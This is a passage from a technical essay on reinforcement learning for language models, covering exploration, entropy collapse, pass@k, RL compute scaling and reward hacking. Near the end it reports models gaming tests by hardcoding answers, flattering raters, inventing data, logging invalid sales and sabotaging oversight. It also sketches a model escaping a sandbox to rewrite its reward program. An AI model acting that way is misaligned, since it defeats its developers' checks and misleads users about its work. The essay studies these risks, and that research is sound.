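rollouts to become common. When each appearance doubles the probability, a one-in-a-million strategy takes off after about 2 million rollouts. When each appearance adds only 10 per cent, it needs 11 million, and the run ends first.

Turner, criticizing selection arguments, gave an extreme example in which AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, could earn an enormous reward from a glitch by performing 300 exact actions in a row. The highest-scoring policy would use the glitch, but training would not find that policy in any realistic amount of time. If each action had a 50% chance of being right, the probability of performing the whole sequence would be about $5 \times 10^{-91}$.

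That number depends heavily on what the system already tends to do. If it has a 90 per cent chance of getting each action right, the probability of completing the sequence is 2 in 100 trillion. At 99 per cent, the probability rises to 5 per cent. A system that understood the glitch well enough to plan the sequence could find it within a few dozen attempts. Partial rewards help almost as much. If every ten correct actions earned a reward, and the system could retain each stretch it found, it could complete the sequence in about 31,000 attempts with only a 50 per cent chance of getting each action right.

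Turner also suggested that an endless run might never find the glitch, because the policy could settle on other strategies too quickly. For example, suppose each update uses 1,000 rollouts, the policy initially exploits the glitch in one rollout in a million, and reinforcing other strategies makes this 1 per cent rarer with each update. The expected number of times the glitch appears over an infinite run is then 0.1, so the chance of ever seeing it is at most 10 per cent. Such a run violates the Q-learning theorem's condition that the learner tries every action infinitely often.

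### When every attempt gets the same score

In GRPO, if the rewards in a prompt's group of rollouts have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out what happens when every rollout fails. Each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every rollout succeeds. With groups of eight, a common size, the chance of a mixed result is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the success rate.

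| Success rate per rollout | Groups of eight with a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

The model therefore rarely learns from the hardest problems or from its few remaining failures on problems it nearly always solves, which slows training.

A rare success counts heavily. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6, while each failure gets about −0.4. But between these successes, updates from other prompts change the same weights. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), these updates can make the rare correct approach even less likely before training has reinforced it often enough.

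The problem is not specific to GRPO. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any prompt $x$,

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible answers. If nearly all the likely answers earn the same low score, $\sigma$ is small and so is the gradient. The theorem bounds the exact gradient, so larger batches of rollouts don't remove the problem. With a pass-or-fail reward, $\sigma$ is about $\sqrt{p}$ for small $p$, and the bound shrinks with the cube root of $p$. The true gradient can be much smaller than the bound, as in the first toy coding task, where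 it was proportional to $p$.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this weakness. If a person supplies the right answer, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. In a model with two possible outputs, the slope of this loss with respect to the right answer's logit has size $1-p$, which is largest when the model rarely gives the right answer.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, a considerable share of prompts had low average reward and almost no variation in reward between answers. One of the three was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage; the pretrained model often just continued the passage instead of answering. On this dataset, the correlation between a prompt's initial variation in reward and how much its reward changed in training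 was 0.48 for RL and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate, changing the temperature and adding an entropy bonus did not fix the problem adequately. A short supervised stage before RL worked better. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 per cent of the prompts let RL reach 96 per cent of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

Current models rarely fail by ignoring the question, so those datasets would cause less trouble today. The theorem still applies to any task that is too hard for the model to solve by luck.

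### Entropy collapse

RL can also cause a model to stop exploring. The *entropy* of a policy measures how unpredictable its choices are:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

The policy's entropy is zero when the model always makes the same choice. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop that ends in *entropy collapse*. Reinforcing successful attempts concentrates the policy on them, a more concentrated policy discovers fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours.

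Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it in 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code for 2,400 gradient steps without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The first 200 steps produced 76 per cent of the performance gain and used up 73 per cent of the entropy. By step 800, the models had made over 93 per cent of their gains. Validation performance $R$ followed

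$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When the entropy runs out, $H = 0$ and performance reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. Take made-up values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$. The score is 0.16 at an entropy of 1 nat, 0.48 at 0.1 nats and 0.50 at zero, so a model with an entropy of 0.1 has almost nothing left to gain. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Switching between three RL algorithms didn't change the curve.

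For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each choice, one policy-gradient update of size $\eta$ changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when the choices that score above average are also the ones the model already favours. Reinforcing a rare choice raises entropy. In the first toy coding task, entropy rises from 0.06 to 0.69 nats as hardcoding goes from 1 to 50 per cent. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the covariance stayed positive and entropy kept falling, which suggests that training mostly reinforced choices the models already favoured.

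The standard remedies did not help. A small entropy bonus had little effect, and a large one made the entropy explode. A medium one and a KL penalty both kept entropy stable, but the bonus did not improve performance and the penalty made it worse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that sampling at a higher temperature only delays the collapse.

Cui and colleagues had more success targeting the few tokens with extremely high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves out about two tokens in 10,000, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

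| Training method | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter model gained 6.4 points with KL-Cov, so its plateau under ordinary GRPO was well below what the model could learn from the same problems. The formula's ceiling is the level where an unmodified run flattens, which can be far below the optimization limit.

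The formula is not universal either. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that other teams saw different patterns with other starting models and data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some researchers have improved performance by deliberately minimizing entropy, which makes it doubtful that entropy itself drives performance. The two results are compatible. If a model's most likely answer is usually right, producing it more often raises the score immediately, and this hinders progress only when further improvement requires an answer the model no longer produces.

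### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If RL can only reinforce what a model samples, it may make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

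Suppose a base model solves problem A 50 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves A 95 per cent of the time and B 0.1 per cent of the time. Its average pass@1 rises from 26 to 48 per cent, but its average pass@256 falls from over 99 per cent to 61 per cent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better at small $k$, but their base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its RL-trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$. During one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. On one competition set, the base model could solve nearly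 every problem that the RL model could. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning could solve a wider range of problems than its base model.

Lower entropy only partly explains why the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer.

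They also measured how much of the base model's potential RL had used. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 on held-out problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Some of the base model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the gap suggests that these runs fell well short of the optimum, even counting only solutions the base model could already find.

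Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers an explanation for the losses. Liu assumes the model has a fixed set of strategies that it shares across prompts, with probabilities that add up to 1. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the prompts, every update that raises average success must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. This trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt. Liu concludes that RL can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. But the proof starts from a fixed set of strategies, so it doesn't show whether RL can build a new strategy out of old ones.

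The paper on ProRL, NVIDIA's method of long training with resets, argued that prolonged RL lets models solve problems they previously could not. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested this in a setting where they could check every step. They pretrained a small model on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then trained it with RL, rewarding only the right final symbol. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more tokens than the model was allowed.

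With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 held-out problems and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, it reliably solved those hardest problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one valid step, a kind of step absent from its pretraining. These combined steps began to spread only around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps around iteration 12,500, so a short run would have ended before most of the change. Supervised training on the model's own successes produced faster gains than RL at first, then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar expansion of ability in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that simplified logic circuits.

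*AuXSpec* (2026) describes another expansion, in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes program specifications. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 33 problems that its starting model couldn't, and the starting model solved only one that the RL model couldn't.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports less favourable results from comparing 20 released RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Most of the gains came from finishing within the token limit or making fewer mistakes. Problems that one model solved and the other got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the RL models' scores. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of these apparent discoveries held up. All 20 starting models already produced long reasoning, which leaves less for RL to add.

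*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both outcomes in the same models. After RL on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1024 on mathematics usually fell. On BoxNet, a planning task where the model had rarely succeeded before, its pass@1024 rose from 34 to 51 per cent. The trained model used fewer approaches per question, yet 12.7 per cent of its answers took an approach missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that those approaches were new, because an approach the base model uses in 5 per cent of its answers will be missing from a sample of 16 about 44 per cent of the time.

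The two sides partly measure different things. A softmax policy gives every answer some probability, so a "new" strategy can only be one that was too rare to find in a given number of attempts. RL makes far more attempts than any pass@k test, and it pools what it learns across prompts. A strategy with a one-in-100,000 chance would appear about 50 times in a run of 5 million rollouts, but a test with 1,024 attempts at one problem would miss it 99 per cent of the time. RL can therefore bring out strategies that look absent from the base model, as long as they are common enough to appear during the run.

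### How much can one bit teach?

Discovery takes more compute on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model could learn per token in pretraining and in RL. For most of pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail rollout provides at most one bit in total, which is 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token rollout and 0.000001 bits per token for a million-token rollout.

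Ord calls these upper limits. Partial credit could provide more than one bit, and knowing whether a task succeeded may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's online comment. Ord guesses that RL produces great depth on the tasks developers choose but little breadth beyond them.

The argument is strongest for knowledge the model lacks. Learning an arbitrary 1,000-bit code from pass-or-fail rewards would take at least 1,000 rollouts, whereas a few hundred tokens of text could contain it. Changing how often a model does something it can already do takes far less information. Picking out a behaviour with probability $p$ requires $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is 6.6 bits for one in a hundred and 20 bits for one in a million. A single bit of reward can reinforce a whole plan because the model has already generated its details.

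Yang cites experiments that fit this account. In one, RL on a single training example recovered most of the gain from a full dataset. In another, spurious rewards reproduced much of RL's benefit. If the model had been learning mathematics from the rewards, neither should have worked so well.

At one bit per rollout, 20 bits would take only 20 million tokens on million-token tasks. But a rollout provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. When success has a one-in-a-million chance, the average rollout provides about 0.00002 bits, and almost all the information comes with the first success. A trillion tokens allows 100 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens, but only a million rollouts of a million tokens. On the longer tasks, a strategy therefore has to be 100 times more common at the start to have the same chance of being found. So Ord's argument applies to the exploration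 gap more than to how quickly RL can strengthen a behaviour once the model has tried it.

### Which strategies remain out of reach

When reinforcement learning stalls, more of the same training barely increases the reward. This differs from a run that a developer stops because of cost or a release date, where the reward would have kept rising if training had continued.

A change of method can end a stall. Cai and colleagues sampled each problem up to 256 times, had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the trained model's ability, and trained on those solutions before resuming RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than in the starting models, while ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points. If only a stall keeps a model from finding a harmful strategy, a better teacher or a different starting model could unintentionally remove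 that protection.

The strategies in arguments about the optimization limit differ greatly in how much exploration they need. A coding model has probably read about hardcoding test answers, and it can do it in a few lines. Flattering a rater is also easy to find, because slightly more flattery can earn slightly more reward and training can reach the strategy gradually. Thinking about what a grader will reward takes only a sentence of reasoning. Incomplete exploration does little to keep training from finding strategies like these.

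Taking control of the scoring system is much harder to discover if it requires a long series of exact steps, such as escaping a sandbox, locating the program that assigns rewards and changing it without causing an error. If only the last step earns a reward, a model that tries steps at random faces the same odds as AlphaStar with its glitch. Real runs don't have enough rollouts to find such a plan by chance. A model that can work out the plan may not need as many, because good planning can raise the probability of getting each step right from 50 per cent to 99. The exploration gap for these strategies therefore depends on how well the model understands its training environment, and that understanding can improve even when the number of rollouts stays the same.

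## How fast has reinforcement learning grown since 2024, and where do its returns level off?

In early 2025, RL accounted for a few per cent of the computation used to train a leading open reasoning model. By May 2026, the coding company Cursor was using several times as much computation for further training as had gone into its base model. This growth does not necessarily close the gap to the highest possible reward quickly, because the gains from RL level off at a point that depends on the training method as well as the amount of computation.

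### How RL compute grew

DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a higher figure for R1, about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 20 per cent of pretraining compute. Epoch's estimate is probably too high, because each chip would have to run at 1.7 times its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic to fit that many operations into 100,000 GPU-hours, and R1's extra RL stages were too short to add many more hours.

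OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after its first full reasoning model, o1. A chart from the launch shows o3 with ten times as much training compute as o1. Epoch AI concluded that the chart almost certainly counts only RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on it has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model could not reach that score with so little total training compute. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more RL compute.

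In July 2025, xAI announced a run that used even more RL relative to pretraining. Its *Grok 4* (2025) describes RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with over ten times as much compute as before. The Information reports ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reproduces a chart from the launch that suggests RL had caught up with pretraining.

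Observers disagreed about whether the chart compares Grok 4's RL and pretraining by GPU time or by operations. Chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL, so equal GPU time would mean fewer operations. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for chip utilization, RL would have had about half as many operations as pretraining. Token prices suggest a larger difference. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists a price five times as high for tokens the model writes as for tokens it reads, and reading uses the hardware in much the same way as pretraining. If prices reflect chip time, RL would have had a fifth as many operations as pretraining in the same GPU time.

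Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold on an unchanged base model for Composer 1.5, and that post-training then used more compute than pretraining. Cursor says 85 per cent of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into additional training and RL. If the other 15 per cent went into pretraining the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, then additional training and RL used 5.7 times as much compute as pretraining.

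That ratio overstates the role of RL, because the additional training included more pretraining on code. It is also unlikely to be typical, because Cursor makes specialized coding models and starts from a base that another company trained. Developers of general-purpose models have mostly described the trend in less detail. For example, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's August statement that it "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for its latest model.

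### Did Epoch AI's forecast come true?

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that this growth would soon slow. RL compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while total compute for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Because RL compute is part of that total, it can't keep growing faster for long. The largest runs used more than $10^{26}$ operations, about 170 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1's RL stage. At its current rate, RL compute would close that gap in seven to eleven months, and its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year.

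RL compute caught up with pretraining compute at some companies roughly when forecast. xAI reported parity two months after the forecast date, but it may have counted generously by using GPU time, a less demanding measure. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. By February 2026, Cursor had used more compute on RL than went into pretraining its base model, but this does not show that RL had reached the scale of the largest runs.

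The slowdown is harder to check because the largest developers publish so little, but the arithmetic makes some slowdown very likely. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL compute from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to 10 per cent raises the total by only 9 per cent. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, RL compute can grow quickly only if the total compute budget does too. In line with this, Cursor is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

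### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict how much a longer RL run would achieve. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They held back 1,000 problems from a collection of 53,000, and every 100 updates they measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each. This pass rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

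$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours and $R_0$ is the initial pass rate. $A$ is the *asymptote*, the pass rate at which the curve flattens for a given model, data set and method. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has reached half of the possible gain, $A - R_0$. The exponent $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises around that midpoint.

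To find the compute needed for a fraction $f$ of the possible gain, we can rearrange the formula:

$$C = C_{\mathrm{mid}}\left(\frac{f}{1-f}\right)^{1/B}$$

| Share of the possible gain | Compute if $B = 1$ | Compute if $B = 1.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × midpoint | 1 × midpoint |
| 90% | 9 × | 3.6 × |
| 99% | 99 × | 15 × |
| 99.9% | 999 × | 58 × |

With an exponent of 1, going from 90 to 99 per cent of the possible gain takes ten times as much compute as reaching 90 per cent did. Stopping at 90 per cent is therefore a sensible economic choice, even though it leaves a tenth of the possible gain unrealised.

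The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half, leaving out the first 1,500 hours, and got $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 10{,}909$. The second half closely followed the prediction.

By the fitted curve, the model had made 93 per cent of its possible gain after 50,000 hours and 98 per cent after 100,000. Its pass rate had at most about 0.03 left to rise in the second half, so the test's success is less dramatic than it sounds. The test does show that the shape of the curve matters. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted an asymptote of 1.0 when fitted to the same data, which would mean solving every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours changed that prediction to 0.74, while the sigmoid's asymptote stayed at 0.645.

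A second large run used Llama 4 Scout, which activates 17 billion parameters for each token. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. The curve levels off at 0.71, and Scout surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

### The ceiling belongs to the recipe

Changing the method moved the asymptote too, even with the same model and problems. The clearest example was a fix for a rounding problem. Large RL systems often use one program to generate rollouts and another to update the weights. The two programs do arithmetic slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, which distorts the update. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers. In their baseline recipe, that change alone raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61.

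Other changes had similar effects once they had combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

| Change to ScaleRL | Asymptote before | Asymptote after |
|---|---|---|
| Room for longer answers, from 14,000 tokens to 32,000 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches, from 768 to 2,048 | 0.610 | 0.645 |
| Larger model, from 8 billion parameters to Scout | 0.610 | 0.710 |

A recipe with a higher ceiling can look worse at first. The version with longer answers had the higher ceiling, but it needed 11,272 GPU-hours to reach half of its possible gain, while the version with shorter answers needed 2,542. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curves put the shorter-answer version at 79 per cent of its possible gain and the longer-answer version at 18 per cent, so a developer who compared them then would have picked the one with the lower ceiling.

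The low-precision run leveled off near 0.52, although the same network could reach at least 0.61 on the same kind of problems. A developer who had seen only that run could easily conclude that the model had learned all it could. The recipe had no KL penalty, so that wasn't what limited the run. Numerical error kept it below the best policy, as poor exploration can also do.

An asymptote is therefore a lower bound on what a network can achieve, and nobody knows the upper bound. The 8-billion-parameter model might be able to reach 0.65 or 0.9 on these problems. A run that the formula puts at 98 per cent of its possible gain is close to the limit of its recipe, but may be far from the optimal policy.

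The size of these effects is uncertain. Khatri and colleagues repeated one run three times and took 0.02 as the margin of error for an asymptote, so the difference between 0.610 and 0.645 is not much larger than noise. The 0.52 is an extrapolation, because the baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model when it already had the rest of ScaleRL. Reversing one design choice at a time mainly changed how quickly the model approached its asymptote, which always stayed within the margin of error. A good recipe seems to have several safeguards against the same failures.

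The ceiling is also measured on new problems, whereas the reward gap concerns the tasks used in training. ScaleRL goes through the training problems repeatedly and drops any that the model solves at least 90 per cent of the time. The model could get nearly all the available reward on many of those problems while its score on new ones levels off at 0.61. A plateau on a validation set therefore doesn't show whether the reward gap is large or small.

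Entropy also doesn't reliably predict where performance levels off. Runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 lost entropy at almost the same rate per update, yet the run with larger batches did much better on outside benchmarks throughout. This is evidence against the idea that performance generally stops improving because entropy runs out.

### Runs that end before the plateau

Several groups found in 2026 that their runs were too short to show a ceiling at all. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess, where they could afford to vary both pretraining and RL. They concluded that a sigmoid's ceiling can't be identified reliably unless a run is long enough to reach it, and only their 20-million-parameter models came close enough. For the rest they used a log-linear law, like the one Amodei assumed for training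 in general:

$$R(C) = R_{\mathrm{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score at some reference amount of compute $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $b$ is the gain per tenfold increase.

This is consistent with a sigmoid, whose middle is nearly straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of 1, the tangent at the midpoint stays within one percentage point of the curve between half and twice the midpoint compute. At four times the midpoint compute, the line is about 5 points too high, and at nine times it reaches 105 per cent of the possible gain.

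Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fitted the laws to the first 200 updates, where the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, and then continued training to update 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on both mathematics and code began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also proved that both laws approximate the same simplified model of RL over a limited range, so a good fit to either is weak evidence about what happens outside that range.

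Commercial runs also show gains with no obvious ceiling. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that training scores for its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes steady improvement throughout RL in both the average score and the best of several attempts. Developers of such models may well be stopping when another tenfold increase in RL training would still help about as much as the last one did.

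### Ord's estimate of the cost

Even if each tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain, the compute needed grows quickly. Ord compared RL with the other way to improve a reasoning model, letting it write more tokens before answering. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, a 100-fold increase in tokens at the time of use raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a 100-fold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. RL's line was about half as steep, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

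The number is a rule of thumb. At 33 points for every 100-fold increase in compute, a 60-point rise takes about 4,300 times the compute. On a later chart, the score rises from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times for the same 60-point rise. Ord also found that o3, trained with ten times as much RL compute as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which fits the same ratio.

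Ord concludes more broadly that RL scaling stops being cheap once RL compute roughly matches pretraining compute. He combines the estimate with older work on inference and guesses that an improvement as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. Starting from Grok 4's level of RL compute, that increase is far beyond any feasible budget.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains from RL come largely through longer outputs, but advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. The charts contain few points, and the o1 chart originally had no numbers on its compute axis. A better RL method can also make the line steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice GRPO's, although at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small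 part of the total cost, and much of the effort since then has gone into new subjects rather than further gains in mathematics and code. Epoch AI adds that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of extra thinking, so RL compute and inference compute aren't fully interchangeable.

Some of the shallow slope may come from rollouts getting longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. A model whose score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates would then show half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Limiting rollout length could avoid some of this extra compute, but it might also lower the maximum score the model can reach.

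If Ord is even roughly right, developers won't get close to perfect scores on hard benchmarks by scaling up one RL recipe. But benchmark scores are different from training reward, so a model can be far from the best possible AIME score and still earn most of the reward available on its training tasks.

### Why the curve keeps restarting

During RL, Cursor's Composer model began to get most of its training problems right, so its developers selected and created harder ones as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase without breaking the rest, and the model has to rebuild it. The reward depends on whether the original tests pass.

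Harder tasks widen the reward gap even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model passes 95 per cent of its tasks, and the developers replace half of them with tasks that it passes 15 per cent of the time. The average pass rate falls to 55 per cent, and the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.45. Developers want the wider gap because the model learns nothing from problems it always solves.

Epoch AI warned in 2025 that suitable problems might run out. So far, demand has created an industry to supply them. SemiAnalysis reports that three suppliers of human data and RL environments, Mercor, Surge and Handshake, each have annualized revenue of over $1 billion. Developers are also moving into new subjects. For Grok 4, xAI extended its verifiable training data from mainly mathematics and code to many other domains, and it plans to move on to complex real-world problems.

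A new base model restarts the curve in a different way. In the chess experiments, models with a lower pretraining loss reached higher scores after the same amount of RL, and models with more pretraining data gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model learning mathematics. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a similar effect in a 30-billion-parameter model that Cursor's developers gave three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical RL. The versions with lower loss before RL earned higher reward after it. Developers therefore can't use the plateau on an old base model to predict where RL on a new one will level off.

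Longer tasks restart the curve again because they allow strategies that don't fit into a shorter attempt. Composer 2 can work beyond the length of its context window by summarizing its progress and continuing from the summary. The final reward applies to the whole chain, so RL also reinforces summaries that helped the model succeed. Composer 2.5's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The added steps are likely to make the best strategy harder to find, so the exploration gap can widen even as RL compute grows.

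A model's distance from the limit therefore varies by task. A coding model may get almost all the available reward on short problems it has trained on for several stages, but very little on week-long projects its developers added last month.

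## What does reward hacking in reasoning models show about how strongly they were optimized?

How often a model hacks depends on the scoring at least as much as on the amount of optimization, so hacking doesn't show that a model is near the optimization limit. In the toy coding task, a model at the limit hardcodes every answer, but a small model can also learn to cheat in three hours if the flaw in the scoring is easy to find. A model with far more training may hardly ever cheat if its developers have fixed the flaws.

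### What researchers found in 2025

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described reasoning models that exploited flaws in their coding environments during training. One remedy was to repair the environments and rewards as new exploits appeared. In June, METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published cases of reward hacking in realistic software tasks, most of them involving OpenAI's o3.

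According to Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model sometimes special-cased coding problems, writing code for the particular test inputs instead of solving the problem. Anthropic attributed this at least partly to RL that had rewarded special-casing. The Claude 4 card reported how often models of both generations did this in realistic coding environments, but gave little detail. In November, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that hacking learned in production RL environments can spread to other misbehaviour, such as sabotaging code and oversight. A released model may therefore show a hack that training did not reward.

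Most of this work covered a narrow range of coding exploits or kept its tests private. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight public settings in which a model can score well without doing what its users want. In a data-entry task, one of the files describing the work is empty, and a model hacks if it invents an answer instead of reporting the gap. In a sales task, the model can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In two programming tasks, one of the tests expects a wrong output, so no correct program passes every test.

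Every frontier model tested hacked at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 hacked most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 least often. xAI had advertised RL "at pretraining scale" for Grok 4, so its high rate fits the idea that more RL means more hacking. But the companies that built these models also differ in their training tasks, graders and remedies for hacking, and one model isn't enough to separate these effects from that of more RL.

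### Three explanations

Reward hacking might be common because strong optimization uncovered flaws that a shorter run would have missed. Or the flaws might have been so easy to find that ordinary exploration soon reached them. More capable models may also recognize more exploits, including some they never encountered in training. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

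| Explanation | Over training steps | Across model sizes | After the environment is repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimization | Hacking appears late, and rarer exploits keep emerging | The amount of RL matters more than size | Further training finds new, less obvious exploits |
| Easy flaws | Hacking appears early and soon levels off | Small models hack too | Hacking stays low unless another easy flaw remains |
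| Greater capability | Hacking may be present from the start and grows with general ability | Larger models hack more after the same training | Capable models exploit any remaining flaw almost at once |

### A hack learned in a hundred updates

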